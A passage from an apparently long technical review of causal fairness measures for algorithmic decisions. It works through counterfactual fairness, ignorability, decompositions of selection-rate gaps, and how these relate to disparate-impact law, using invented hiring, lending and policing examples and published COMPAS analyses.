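P(*D*(*a*′) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*D*(*a*) = 1 | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every group *a*, every other group *a*′ and every set of recorded features *x*. In words, take all the people in one group who have the same record. Their chance of the favourable decision must be the same as it would have been if they had belonged to another group.

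Both sides of the equation concern the same people. The left-hand side is not the hiring rate of people in the other group who have the same record, because a change of group might have changed the record. An applicant without a certificate might have had one. To calculate the left-hand side, an analyst needs a causal model and takes three steps:

1. Use the person's record to infer their background variables, which are the unrecorded causes of what the record contains.
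2. Change the person's group in the model.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on group, while leaving the background variables alone.

An applicant of the disadvantaged faith who lives near the centre but has no certificate has a 10% chance of being hired. Suppose the analyst scores each applicant's personal obstacles from 0 to 1, with every score equally common. Applicants earn the certificate if their score is below 0.3 + 0.2*A* + 0.3*Z*. This applicant's limit was 0.6, so their score must be between 0.6 and 1. In the advantaged group, the limit would have been 0.8, and half of the people with scores between 0.6 and 1 would have earned the certificate. The applicant's chance of being hired would therefore have been 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 45%.

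Now suppose instead that the obstacles a person would face as a member of one faith have nothing to do with those they would face as a member of the other. The missing certificate then tells the analyst nothing about what would have happened in the advantaged group, where 80% of people living near the centre earn one. The chance of being hired would have been 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%. The two models give these results for members of the disadvantaged group who live near the centre:

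| | Actual chance of being hired | If in the advantaged group, same obstacles | If in the advantaged group, unrelated obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has a certificate | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Has no certificate | 10% | 45% | 60% |
| Both together | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The models agree on the bottom row, and so on the average effect, but they disagree about individuals. The employer is unfair to certificate holders under the first model but not under the second. The second is far-fetched, since a diligent person would probably be diligent in either faith, but no hiring records could refute it. Even an experiment that assigned people to faiths at random could not, because it would show each person's outcome under only one faith. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out more generally that an experiment can in principle establish an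 average effect, but claims about individuals need assumptions that nobody can test. They accept such assumptions because they want to be able to say whether a decision was fair to a particular person.

Kusner and colleagues proved that a classifier is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or through other variables. The invented employer could therefore ignore certificates and hire everyone who lives near the training centre. This would be counterfactually fair, but it would select 60% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group, a ratio of 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. Kusner and colleagues anticipate cases like this, in which a classifier uses a cause of the protected attribute, and argue that the list of protected attributes is incomplete. If race is on the list, for example, the mother's race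 should be too. By the same reasoning, home region would join religion on the list, though few legislators would expect to have to protect it.

### A classifier that ignores the group

Suppose the employer replaces its interviewers with a classifier that never sees religion and hires people with probability 0.15 + 0.5*W*. Changing only the religion stated on an applicant's form would not change their chance of being hired. But the classifier selects 49% of the advantaged group and 36% of the disadvantaged group, a ratio of 0.73. The classifier is also not counterfactually fair, because religion still affects who has a certificate. The total effect of religion has fallen from 20 points to 10.

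"Changing the group" can therefore mean changing only what the employer is told, as researchers do when they send out matched applications, or changing the attribute together with everything that would have followed from it. Researchers disagree about whether the wider change belongs under disparate treatment or disparate impact. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe the whole attribute family as a way of codifying disparate treatment. Makhlouf and colleagues classify the total effect as a measure of disparate impact, and reserve disparate treatment for measures that separate the paths by which an attribute influences a decision. Neither label fits the total effect well. An employer that applies a certificate requirement evenly to both faiths is not treating anyone worse because of religion, although religion has a total effect on its decisions. The rule of hiring everyone near the centre shows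 that the total effect does not measure disparate impact either.

Leaving out the protected attribute can even create a disparity. In an example by Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and to have accidents. Members of one race also tend to buy red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges them. If it uses both colour and race, it can adjust for the effect of race on car choice and estimate aggressiveness itself. In a linear model, the resulting prices are counterfactually fair, even though the insurer takes race into account.

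The employer has another option, which is to change how it uses certificates. Suppose it halves their weight and raises everyone's basic chance to 0.2875, so that it still hires 42.5% of all applicants. The table compares four practices with that same overall rate:

| Practice | Hired, advantaged | Hired, disadvantaged | Gap | Ratio | Certificate holders among those hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
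| Uses religion and certificate | 54% | 31% | 23 points | 0.57 | 86% |
| Ignores religion | 49% | 36% | 13 points | 0.73 | 84% |
| Ignores religion, certificate at half weight | 46% | 39% | 6.5 points | 0.86 | 70% |
| Picks at random | 42.5% | 42.5% | 0 | 1 | 55% |

Every row has the same applicants, with the same faiths, homes and certificates. Only the practice changes, so the differences between rows are practice comparisons. Halving the certificate's weight removes 6.5 points of the gap, and showing this doesn't require imagining an applicant with a different religion.

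### What must a plaintiff show?

Title VII requires a plaintiff to prove that the employer uses a particular practice that "causes a disparate impact". The cause here is the practice, not the applicant's race or sex. The natural way to test this is to keep the applicants the same, change the practice and measure how much the gap changes, as in the earlier calculation for the diploma requirement.

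For the classifier that ignores religion, the certificate accounts for all 13 points if the alternative is to disregard certificates, and for 6.5 points if the alternative is to give them half the weight. A claim about a practice's effect is therefore incomplete until the plaintiff says what the employer would do instead.

In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to link a disparity to a specific employment practice. The plaintiffs had shown that nonwhite workers held a high percentage of an Alaskan salmon company's cannery-line jobs and a low percentage of its other jobs. The Court held that this was not enough, because an imbalance can have many innocent causes. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, Congress kept the requirement to identify a specific practice when it amended Title VII in 1991.

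In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court extended disparate-impact liability to housing, but the majority held that a claim must fail if the plaintiff cannot identify a policy that causes the disparity. The majority called this a "robust causality requirement", which the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains as a duty to show more than a mere imbalance. A Dallas organisation had challenged the way Texas allocated tax credits for low-income housing between the inner city and the suburbs. The majority doubted that this claim would succeed, since the plaintiff might only be second-guessing a choice between two reasonable approaches. It also warned that causation could be hard to prove because many factors influence where developers build (quoted in the case summary *Fair Housing Act*).

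The requirement is meant, in the Court's words, to protect defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". The better reading is that a defendant answers for what its practice adds to the disparity in jobs or homes, whatever the origin of the differences on which the practice operates. On a narrower reading, defendants would answer only for differences among applicants that they had themselves produced. The employer in the example would then owe no explanation for any of the 13 points that the certificate contributes, because 3 arise from where members of the disadvantaged faith live and 10 from a difference in schooling, and it created neither difference. But on that reading Duke Power should have won, since it was not responsible for how many Black North Carolinians had finished school. The majority's own examples also support the first reading. It treated as central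 to the doctrine a case from Louisiana, where after Hurricane Katrina a local ordinance allowed owners to rent homes only to blood relatives in an area that was 88% white. The ordinance would have kept Black tenants out, although it had not made the area white.

Some lower courts have read the requirement more strictly. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Dallas-area landlords who refused to accept federal rent vouchers, holding that the plaintiff had not alleged facts that could establish robust causation (Justia, *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co*, 2019). A practice comparison would estimate how many more Black tenants the buildings would have had if the landlords had accepted vouchers. That is hard to estimate before a plaintiff has access to the landlords' records. Bourland (2017) had already called the requirement poorly defined,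 warning that it blurred the line between disparate impact and disparate treatment and put well-pleaded claims at risk of dismissal.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

The last step of a Title VII case compares the employer's practice with a named alternative. Suppose the plaintiff proposes that the employer halve the weight it gives to certificates. This would cut the gap from 13 points to 6.5, and the share of certificate holders among those hired would drop from 84% to 70%. If certificates do not predict good work, the employer loses nothing. But if 80% of certificate holders and 60% of other applicants would perform well, the share of good workers among those hired falls from 77% to 74%.

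Whether that loss defeats the claim depends on how closely the alternative must match the original. The Office of Legal Counsel requires the alternative to be equally effective and also considers its cost. It would find for the employer if the matter were reasonably debatable, so a loss of three points would defeat the claim. In lending, by contrast, Watkins and Chen reported in 2024 that regulators might expect evidence that a lender had chosen the least discriminatory of the models that provided enough value. Under that standard, a small loss could be acceptable. They added that a bank must use a less discriminatory model if it finds one while preparing its defence.

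Classifiers make these comparisons much easier. When people make the decisions, nobody can observe what they would have decided under another practice. But an employer can run two versions of a program on the same applicants and record both decisions for each. The result is exact for those applicants, though it may not hold for future ones. For example, if the employer announced that certificates mattered less, more people without one would apply and fewer would earn one. Effectiveness is harder to establish than the gap, because the alternative would select some people the employer rejected, and finding out how they would have performed requires a decision comparison.

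### Research and law

Disparate-impact law thus mainly concerns the practice comparison, while most causal research on fairness concerns the attribute comparison. When Nilforoshan and colleagues introduce their two families, they cite eight works for the attribute family and four for the decision family. This rough count suggests why an employer could commission a careful causal analysis of its classifier and still not learn whether a plaintiff would have a case. The employer could not tell from an estimate that religion has a total effect of 10 points which practice to change, or how much the gap would fall.

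Some lawyers think the attribute comparison is more central to the doctrine. Zatz (2016), in *Disparate Impact and the Unity of Equality Law*, argues that disparate-impact claims concern an injury to individuals he calls "status causation", which means suffering harm at work because of one's race, sex or other protected status. This would explain why the law protects particular people and not just group averages. It would also change which harms count. A practice comparison would include an applicant who lacks a certificate only because she lives far from the training centre, but she would have lacked one in either faith, so it is hard to see how she suffered because of her religion.

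The Office of Legal Counsel, by contrast, keeps the practice comparison and demands strict proof of it, but only as evidence of intent. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject this view in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the statute expressly states the standard and does not require proportional results, that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that the Office's opinions do not bind the courts. On either view, a plaintiff must show how the practice affected the gap.

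## When does a gap in selection rates equal the effect of group membership?

Hiring records contain the parity gap, but not the decisions that applicants would have received as members of the other group. The gap still equals the average effect of the attribute if the two groups would have had the same selection rate under the same membership:

P(*D*(*a*) = 1 | *A* = 1) = P(*D*(*a*) = 1 | *A* = 0), for *a* = 0 and *a* = 1.

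Statisticians call this condition ignorability. The proof takes two steps. Members of the advantaged group actually receive *D*(1) and members of the disadvantaged group actually receive *D*(0), so

parity gap = P(*D*(1) = 1 | *A* = 1) − P(*D*(0) = 1 | *A* = 0).

Under ignorability, each probability is the same in both groups and therefore in the whole sample. The gap becomes

P(*D*(1) = 1) − P(*D*(0) = 1),

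which is the average effect.

Random assignment guarantees ignorability in an experiment. Religion and race are not randomly assigned, so an analyst has to argue for ignorability from a causal graph. Ignorability holds if the attribute and the decision have no common cause, if they are linked only through the attribute's own effects, and if the sample was not selected on the consequences of the attribute.

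To see how far off the gap is when ignorability fails, add and subtract the selection rate that the disadvantaged group would have had as members of the advantaged group:

parity gap = [P(*D*(1) = 1 | *A* = 0) − P(*D*(0) = 1 | *A* = 0)] + [P(*D*(1) = 1 | *A* = 1) − P(*D*(1) = 1 | *A* = 0)].

The first bracket is the effect on the disadvantaged group. The second is the gap that would remain if everybody belonged to the advantaged group. For the hypothetical employer with the training centre, the first is 20 points and the second is 3 points.

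### Common causes

Three points out of 23 is a small error, but a common cause can also hide an effect completely. Makhlouf and colleagues imagine a program that decides which teachers to fire, and ask whether it penalises those whose classes began the year with low marks. The school's neighbourhood influences both the marks and the decision:

| Neighbourhood | Classes with low initial marks | Teachers fired, low initial marks | Teachers fired, high initial marks |
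| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-income | 20% | 25% | 6.75% |
| Low-income | 80% | 1% | 2% |

With equal numbers of classes in each neighbourhood, the program fires 5.8% of the teachers with low-scoring classes and 5.8% of the others, so the gap is zero. But it would fire 13% of teachers if they all had low-scoring classes, and 4.4% if they all had high-scoring ones. The program fires a high share of the teachers with low-scoring classes in rich neighbourhoods, but there are so few of them that they have little effect on the overall rates. An analyst who knew the graph could recover the effect by comparing teachers within each neighbourhood and averaging the results across neighbourhoods.

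### Selection into the data

Police records show the other way in which the equality can fail. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each group carry an illegal weapon. Officers stop the same share of armed people in both groups, but they stop unarmed members of group 2 four times as often. They arrest everyone they find with a weapon and nobody else:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armed people stopped | 50 | 50 |
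| Unarmed people stopped | 50 | 200 |
| Arrested, among all 1,000 people | 5% | 5% |
| Arrested, among those stopped | 50% | 20% |

If officers would have stopped the same armed people whatever their group, group membership has no effect on anyone's chance of arrest. But an analyst who has only the records of stops will find a 30-point gap that appears to favour group 2. The gap exists because officers stop members of group 2 on weaker grounds, so the group's stops include more people whom officers have no reason to arrest. Similarly, in the New York stops that Jung and colleagues studied, stopped white people were more likely to be armed than stopped Black people. Comparing arrests per stop in such data would tend to understate any bias against Black people.

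The COMPAS data have a similar problem, because they include only people the police had arrested. *D-BIAS* (2022) notes that Black people make up 60% of the defendants in its version of the file, compared with 17% of Florida's population. The comparison is rough, since that version has only Black and white defendants from one county, but it is a reason to doubt that the two groups entered the file in the same way.

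Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, worked out when the equality still holds in a selected sample. They assumed that sex at birth is as good as random in the general population. Ignorability then holds in the sample only if a change of sex would multiply everybody's chance of being in it by the same factor. For law school applicants, ignorability would mean that the men who applied, had they been born female, would on average have had the same grades and test scores as the women who applied. They think this is unlikely if society steers some women away from law, and plainly false for the 1950s, when many of those men would not have gone to college had they been born female.

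Arithmetic is enough to refute the condition for the Adult data set, a census extract that researchers often use to test fairness methods. The data set includes everyone in the census who worked at least some hours, earned more than $100 and met a few similar rules. Women in the population were 47.5% as likely as men to be included. Under the condition, every woman would have been 1/0.475, or 2.1, times as likely to be included had she been a man. But a woman who met the rules was already certain to be included, so her probability could not have been higher.

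Fawkes and colleagues left race out of this analysis because they did not think ignorability was plausible for race, even in a whole population. A child's race at birth is associated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood, all of which affect later decisions.

### Zero gaps and zero effects

Even where ignorability holds, a zero gap shows only that the average effect is zero. Suppose an employer has two branches with equal numbers of applicants from each of two faiths. One branch hires only members of the first faith, and the other hires only members of the second. The employer hires half of each group, so there is no gap, but every applicant's religion determines whether they get the job. If applicants changed faith, half would lose the job and half would get it, so the effects average to zero.

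Conversely, we can safely infer no gap from no effect only under ignorability. If religion does not affect the decision about any applicant, the first bracket in the equation above is zero, but the second may not be, as with the rule of hiring everyone who lives near the training centre.

### Is counterfactual fairness just statistical parity?

A decision is counterfactually fair if people with a given record would have had the same chance of selection in another group. Averaging that requirement over the records in a group makes the first bracket zero, and ignorability makes the second zero. So under ignorability, every counterfactually fair classifier satisfies statistical parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a model of Berkeley's admissions with no common causes, so in that model evidence against parity is also evidence against counterfactual fairness.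 By that test, Berkeley was unfair to women in 1973. The gap came from the departments they applied to, but counterfactual fairness counts every path from sex to admission, including the one through choice of department.

Researchers disagree about whether statistical parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any classifier with statistical parity can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial modification. Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model whose background variables are independent of the protected attribute. Their proof uses the classifier's own prediction as the background variable, since parity makes that prediction independent of group. The modified classifier returns this variable. Changing a person's group in the model doesn't change the background variable, so the prediction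 stays the same.

Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, replied with a counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). The counterexample assumes that test scores follow a bell curve in each group and that ignorability holds. The classifier converts each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the person's own group. The converted scores have the same distribution in both groups, so any cutoff gives statistical parity.

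Whether the classifier is counterfactually fair depends on how a person's score in one group relates to the score the same person would have had in the other. Take an employer that hires everyone above their own group's average, and an applicant who is one standard deviation above it:

| Correlation between a person's scores in the two groups | Chance that the employer would have hired this applicant in the other group |
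| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0 | 50% |

The employer actually hires the applicant, so counterfactual fairness requires the answer to be 100%. The answer is 100% only if the correlation is 1, meaning that everyone would keep the same rank in either group. No data can reveal the correlation, as with the personal obstacles in the earlier example.

The two sides disagree about whether the analyst may choose any causal model that fits the predictions. Rosenblatt and Witter allow this, and they explicitly contrast their setting with that of Nilforoshan and colleagues, who showed that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the model is given. Silva requires the model to describe how group membership really affects people. Silva is right about what counterfactual fairness means. A model whose background variable is the prediction itself assumes that a person would have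 received the same prediction in the other group, which is what a test of counterfactual fairness is supposed to check.

Rosenblatt and Witter have a stronger case about practice. Many applied models use an equation such as *X* = *A* + *ε*, where a person's background term *ε* stays the same whatever their group. Such a model assumes that everyone keeps their rank, so the correlation is 1. Silva accepts that parity can deliver counterfactual fairness in such a model, but attributes this to the strong causal assumption. Fawkes and colleagues add that an analyst who fits a model that implies ignorability when it is false will get statistical parity in the data but no causal guarantee. An organisation that buys a "counterfactually fair" classifier may therefore be getting only statistical parity.

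Rosenblatt and Witter also reported that two simple methods for achieving parity beat three published methods for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva objects that their implementation of one of the three removed only the protected attribute and kept everything it influences, contrary to the method Kusner and colleagues proposed.

### Three kinds of flawed data

If the data are biased in a known way, counterfactual fairness may correspond to a different statistical measure. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, matched three kinds of bias with three measures. Applied to a lender, the essential parts of their graphs are:

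```
Measurement error:
  Income --> True repayment --> Recorded repayment <-- Group

Selection on the label:
  Income --> Repayment --> In the file <-- Group

Selection on predictors:
  Repayment <-- Income --> In the file <-- Group
```

Group may also influence other features, such as an applicant's choice of bank branch, provided that these have no bearing on repayment. The result rests on three assumptions:

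1. Group has no causes in common with the other variables.
2. Among people of the same group, only features that group does not influence help to predict the outcome. Anthis and Veitch call the association between group and outcome "purely spurious" in this case.
3. No two effects cancel exactly, an assumption known as faithfulness.

A counterfactually fair lender can use only features that group does not influence, so here it uses income. Whether its decisions satisfy a given measure depends on whether income is associated with group in the data. Two rules for reading graphs determine whether it is. A variable blocks association along a path if the arrows on both sides point into it, unless the analyst holds it fixed or selects people by it. Any other variable along the path lets association through unless the analyst holds it fixed.

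Suppose each group has 1,000 people, half of them with a steady income. Of those with a steady income 80% repay, and of the others 40% do. The lender approves everyone with a steady income. Its decisions are the same throughout, and only the data about group 2 change:

- In the file with measurement error, a clerk records half of group 2's repaid loans as defaults.
- In the file selected on the label, half of group 2's defaulters are missing.
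- In the file selected on predictors, half of group 2's members without a steady income are missing.

| | Approved | Approved, among repayers | Approved, among defaulters | Repaid, among approved | Repaid, among rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1, every file | 50% | 67% | 25% | 80% | 40% |
| Group 2, measurement error | 50% | 67% | 43% | 40% | 20% |
| Group 2, selection on the label | 56% | 67% | 25% | 89% | 57% |
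| Group 2, selection on predictors | 67% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |

Under measurement error, true repayment and group both affect recorded repayment. This blocks the only path between income and group, so the two are unrelated and the lender satisfies statistical parity. Equalized odds fails because it compares people with the same recorded repayment, and holding that variable fixed opens the path, which makes income and group related.

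Selection on the label opens the path at "In the file", which creates an association between income and group. The path runs through repayment, so comparing people with the same repayment closes it, and the lender satisfies equalized odds. Under selection on predictors, the path between repayment and group runs through income. Comparing people with the same income closes it, so repayment is equally common in both groups among people with the same prediction. Anthis and Veitch call this calibration, which for a yes-or-no prediction is what earlier sections called predictive parity.

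The third match is less general than the other two. It works in the example because everyone the lender approves has the same chance of repaying. Suppose instead that the lender approves both high earners, 90% of whom repay, and medium earners, 60% of whom repay. Both groups have 100 of each, but half of group 2's medium earners are missing from the file. Then 75% of the approved members of group 1 repay, compared with 80% in group 2. A score that gave each person's chance of repaying would still be calibrated, but the yes-or-no decision fails predictive parity, for the same reason that a single cutoff produces unequal error rates.

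Anthis and Veitch tested their matches on the Adult data, using an invented protected attribute and adding each bias in turn. For a counterfactually fair classifier, the groups differed by at most 0.4 percentage points on the matching measure and by 8 to 82 points on the others. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but because they built the biases themselves, it cannot show which graph describes a real data set.

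They also claim that a classifier satisfying the matching measure is counterfactually fair, and propose training classifiers to satisfy it for that reason. This claim depends on faithfulness. Suppose half of each group has a steady income, and a lender approves people with a steady income in group 1 and people without one in group 2. The lender approves half of each group, which satisfies statistical parity, but every applicant would get the opposite decision if they had the same income and belonged to the other group. Faithfulness excludes this case as a coincidence. That is reasonable when nobody arranged the effects, but a company that trains a classifier to have no gap is arranging for them to cancel.

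For COMPAS, the measure that corresponds to counterfactual fairness depends on the causal graph. If the only problem is measurement error, the measure is statistical parity, which COMPAS fails by 24 points. If the sample is selected on the label, the measure is equalized odds, which COMPAS also fails. If the sample is selected on predictors, the measure is calibration, which COMPAS comes close to satisfying. The scores therefore look counterfactually unfair on the first two graphs and roughly fair on the third, and the data cannot identify the right graph. The second assumption is doubtful on all three graphs, because policing may affect how many prior arrests a Black defendant has, and prior arrests help to predict rearrest.

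### Estimates of the effect

Some researchers have tried to estimate the effect of group membership by adjusting for recorded differences between groups. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Khademi, Lee and colleagues, 2019) defines two criteria based on this effect. FACE ("fair on average causal effect") is met when the average effect across the whole population is zero, and FACT ("fair on average causal effect on the treated") is met when the average effect on members of one group is zero.

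To estimate the first, Khademi and colleagues gave more weight to people whose features were unusual for their group, so that the weighted groups resembled each other. To estimate the second, they matched each member of the protected group with similar people outside it, using four matching methods. In both cases they then ran a regression that adjusted for the features again. The results are odds relative to the comparison group, so 1 means no effect. The last row comes from *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction* (Khademi and Honavar, 2019), which applied the matching methods to COMPAS's predictions for 3,373 defendants in ProPublica's file on violent reoffending.

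| Comparison | Whole population (FACE) | Protected group (FACT) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women's odds of earning over $50,000, relative to men (Adult) | 0.34 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Black-Hispanic men's odds of arrest after a stop, relative to white men (New York, 2014) | 1.31 | 1.05 to 1.38, none significant |
| Black defendants' odds of a prediction that they will reoffend, relative to white defendants (COMPAS) | not estimated | 1.3 to 2.1, two of four significant |

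Neither paper gives the raw gap for comparison. Khademi and colleagues suggest that the two measures disagree about New York because they average over different people. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the estimates from weighting and from their preferred matching method differ by 0.12 on the regression's scale, less than the standard error of either. Both estimates also describe only people whom officers had already stopped.

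Khademi and Honavar preferred the matching method that gave odds of 1.87 because it produced the closest matches while keeping the most defendants. They reported that all four COMPAS estimates would withstand a large amount of unrecorded confounding. It is unclear what this means for the two estimates that were not significant.

None of these figures is a total effect, because Khademi and colleagues adjusted for every recorded feature, 45 in the Adult data and 73 in the New York data. The Adult features include weekly working hours, which sex may influence. For the invented employer, adjusting for certificates as well as home region would cut the estimate from 20 points, the total effect, to 10. Khademi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that few recorded variables could cause race or sex, and that their estimates probably represent direct effects.

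Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, did set causal estimates beside a raw disparity. They analysed 60,789 COMPAS scores, a larger file than the one in ProPublica's main tables, and compared Black defendants with everybody else. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely to have a high-risk score, which they report as a ratio of 0.48. They then estimated the effect of race on the score by weighting, by three kinds of matching, and with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the data into sets of similar people and compares the groups within each set:

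| Method | Estimated effect of being Black |
| --- | --- |
| Weighting (FACE) | 0.19 |
| Matching (FACT) | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Causal forest | 0.12 |

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai interpret these figures as scores 12% to 19% higher for Black defendants than for otherwise similar defendants. But the units are unclear, so we cannot tell how much of the raw disparity the effect would explain. If the estimates are points on COMPAS's ten-point scale, the increase is only 3% to 5% of the average score in the file, which was 3.6.

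The adjustment is a bigger problem. The text lists criminal history among the factors held constant, but the published table of variables contains no prior offences and no current charge. It contains age, sex, marital status, legal status, whether the defendant was in custody, and the recommended level of supervision. Because prior offences are missing, some of the difference attributed to race may be due to criminal records. Adjusting for the recommended level of supervision probably shrinks the estimated difference, since the recommendation is likely to follow from the score, and defendants with the same recommendation will tend to have similar scores whatever their race. The estimates are therefore neither a total effect nor a clean direct effect, and they could be too high or too low.

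To estimate the total effect of race on COMPAS scores, an analyst would have to adjust for circumstances at birth that are associated with race, such as parents' wealth, but not for anything that race may have influenced, including custody and prior arrests. COMPAS files do not record the circumstances at birth. The analyst would also need data on people whom the police never arrested, because some of them would have been in the files if they had been of another race.

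## How can a gap be divided among its causes?

The invented employer hires 54% of applicants from the advantaged faith and 31% of those from the disadvantaged one. Of the 23-point gap, 20 points are the total effect of religion and 3 come from where applicants live. An analyst can divide the 20 points again, because religion affects hiring both through certificates and through the interviewers' preferences, and a court might excuse one and not the other. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, showed how to divide any parity gap into three parts:

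- The direct part is due to the attribute itself, here the interviewers' preference.
- The indirect part is due to things the attribute influences, here certificates.
- The spurious part is due to causes or associations shared with the attribute, here home region.

### The formula

Each part is a comparison of counterfactuals. Let *D*(*a*, *W*(*a*′)) be the decision an applicant would receive if the interviewers treated them as a member of group *a*, but they had the certificate status they would have had in group *a*′. *D*(1, *W*(0)), for example, combines the interviewers' preference for the advantaged faith with the schooling of the disadvantaged one. The three parts are

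- direct = P(*D*(1, *W*(0)) = 1 | *A* = 0) − P(*D*(0) = 1 | *A* = 0)
- indirect = P(*D*(1, *W*(0)) = 1 | *A* = 0) − P(*D*(1) = 1 | *A* = 0)
- spurious = P(*D*(1) = 1 | *A* = 0) − P(*D*(1) = 1 | *A* = 1)

and the formula is

parity gap = direct − indirect − spurious.

The minus signs are there because the indirect and spurious parts run in the opposite direction, from the advantaged condition to the disadvantaged one. The hiring model gives these rates:

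| Applicants | Interviewers treat them as | Certificates as they would be in | Hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disadvantaged | Disadvantaged | Disadvantaged group | 31% |
| Disadvantaged | Advantaged | Disadvantaged group | 41% |
| Disadvantaged | Advantaged | Advantaged group | 51% |
| Advantaged | Advantaged | Advantaged group | 54% |

The direct part is 41 − 31 = 10 points, the indirect part is 41 − 51 = −10, and the spurious part is 51 − 54 = −3. The gap is the direct part minus the other two, or 10 − (−10) − (−3) = 23 points.

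The two middle rows never happen, but an analyst can calculate them from hiring records if the graph is right and no unrecorded factor links the variables. The direct part, for instance, is

Σ [P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 1, *w*, *z*) − P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 0, *w*, *z*)] × P(*w*, *z* | *A* = 0),

where the sum runs over every combination of certificate status *w* and home region *z*. In words, take the difference in hiring rates between applicants of different faiths with the same certificate status and home region, then average it over the disadvantaged group. This is much the same comparison as a kitchen-sink regression makes. The graph is what justifies calling the result a direct effect.

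A single practice can contribute to more than one part of the gap. Rewarding certificates produces the indirect part, and it also produces the 3 spurious points because people near the training centre are more likely to hold certificates. If the employer stopped considering certificates, the gap would fall by 13 points, the sum of the two parts, so a plaintiff who challenges the use of certificates is challenging both.

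### Two answers from one formula

In the hiring model the effects add up, so the analyst can start from either group and get the same result. In general the choice of starting group matters, and Zhang and Bareinboim's theorem has a second version that starts from the other group. The six Berkeley departments show how much the two versions can differ. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, draw a graph for Berkeley in which sex influences admission directly and through the choice of department. On that graph the gap has no spurious part, and the unrounded gap in favour of men is 14 points.

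- Start from the women, and suppose that each department had admitted them at the rate for men. Their overall admission rate would still have been 30%. The direct part is zero, and choice of department accounts for all 14 points.
- Start from the men, and suppose that each department had admitted them at the rate for women. Their rate would have risen from 45% to about 52%. The direct part is 7 points in favour of women, and choice of department accounts for 21 points.

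The answers differ because far more men than women applied to department A, which admitted women at a much higher rate than men. Neither answer is a mistake, so someone defending the university and someone suing it could each choose the one that helps their case.

### What the total can hide

A gap can be zero because large parts cancel out. The invented employer could eliminate its 23-point gap by replacing the interviewers' 10-point preference for the advantaged faith with a 13-point preference for the disadvantaged one. The direct part would then be −13 points, the indirect part 10 and the spurious part 3, which add up to zero. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a more extreme case, in which a direct part and an indirect part of about 80 points each left a gap of less than 1 point.

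They also simulated the reverse, a gap without any effect, as when the employer hires everyone who lives near the training centre. In their simulation, a company hires only educated applicants in a society where education makes people less religious. The decomposition assigned the whole gap between religious and non-religious applicants to the spurious part. Whether the company has done anything wrong depends on whether the job requires education, which the decomposition does not measure.

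### Dividing a gap in error rates

In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018), Zhang and Bareinboim divided gaps in error rates by a parallel formula:

error-rate gap = direct − indirect − spurious,

where each part now compares people with the same true outcome. Take a white defendant who was not rearrested. The direct part is the change in his chance of a higher-risk label if the program had treated him as Black but his age and prior convictions had stayed the same. For the indirect part, only his convictions change, to those he would have had as a Black defendant who was not rearrested. The spurious part compares Black and white defendants who were not rearrested, supposing that all of them had been of the same race.

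Restricting the comparison to people with the same outcome can create a spurious part where there was none. Race, age and convictions all influence rearrest, and selecting people by a common effect creates associations among its causes. Suppose that age is unrelated to race and that a program labels all younger people higher risk, considering nothing else. Each group has 100 younger and 100 older people, but the police rearrest 20 of the younger people in group 1 and 80 of those in group 2:

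| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled higher risk | 50% | 50% |
| Younger people not rearrested | 80 | 20 |
| Older people not rearrested | 80 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 80 of 160, or 50% | 20 of 100, or 20% |

The parity gap and all its parts are zero. The false positive rates differ by 30 points, and this gap is entirely spurious because the label depends only on age, which race does not influence.

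The parts of an error-rate gap are also harder to estimate. Because prior convictions influence rearrest, choosing people who were not rearrested also selects people with fewer convictions, and adjusting for age and sex does not correct this. Zhang and Bareinboim's formulas therefore cannot estimate the parts for a classifier that uses prior convictions, as COMPAS does in their graph, so they had to leave convictions out of their own classifier. Their final classifier, whose error-rate gap also had almost no direct part, was correct 72.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for an unrestricted one.

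In simulated data, every part of the gap could be calculated. One classifier was trained for accuracy alone, and a second also had to halve the gap in false positive rates. The second was just as accurate and cut the gap from 48 to 24 points, but the direct part grew from 38 to 62 points. The direct part had the opposite sign to the overall gap, and the other two parts together stayed at 86 points, so the whole reduction came from giving more weight to group membership. A third classifier, which had to limit each part separately, also had a 24-point gap, but its direct part was 19 points and its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

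### Business necessity as a list of permitted paths

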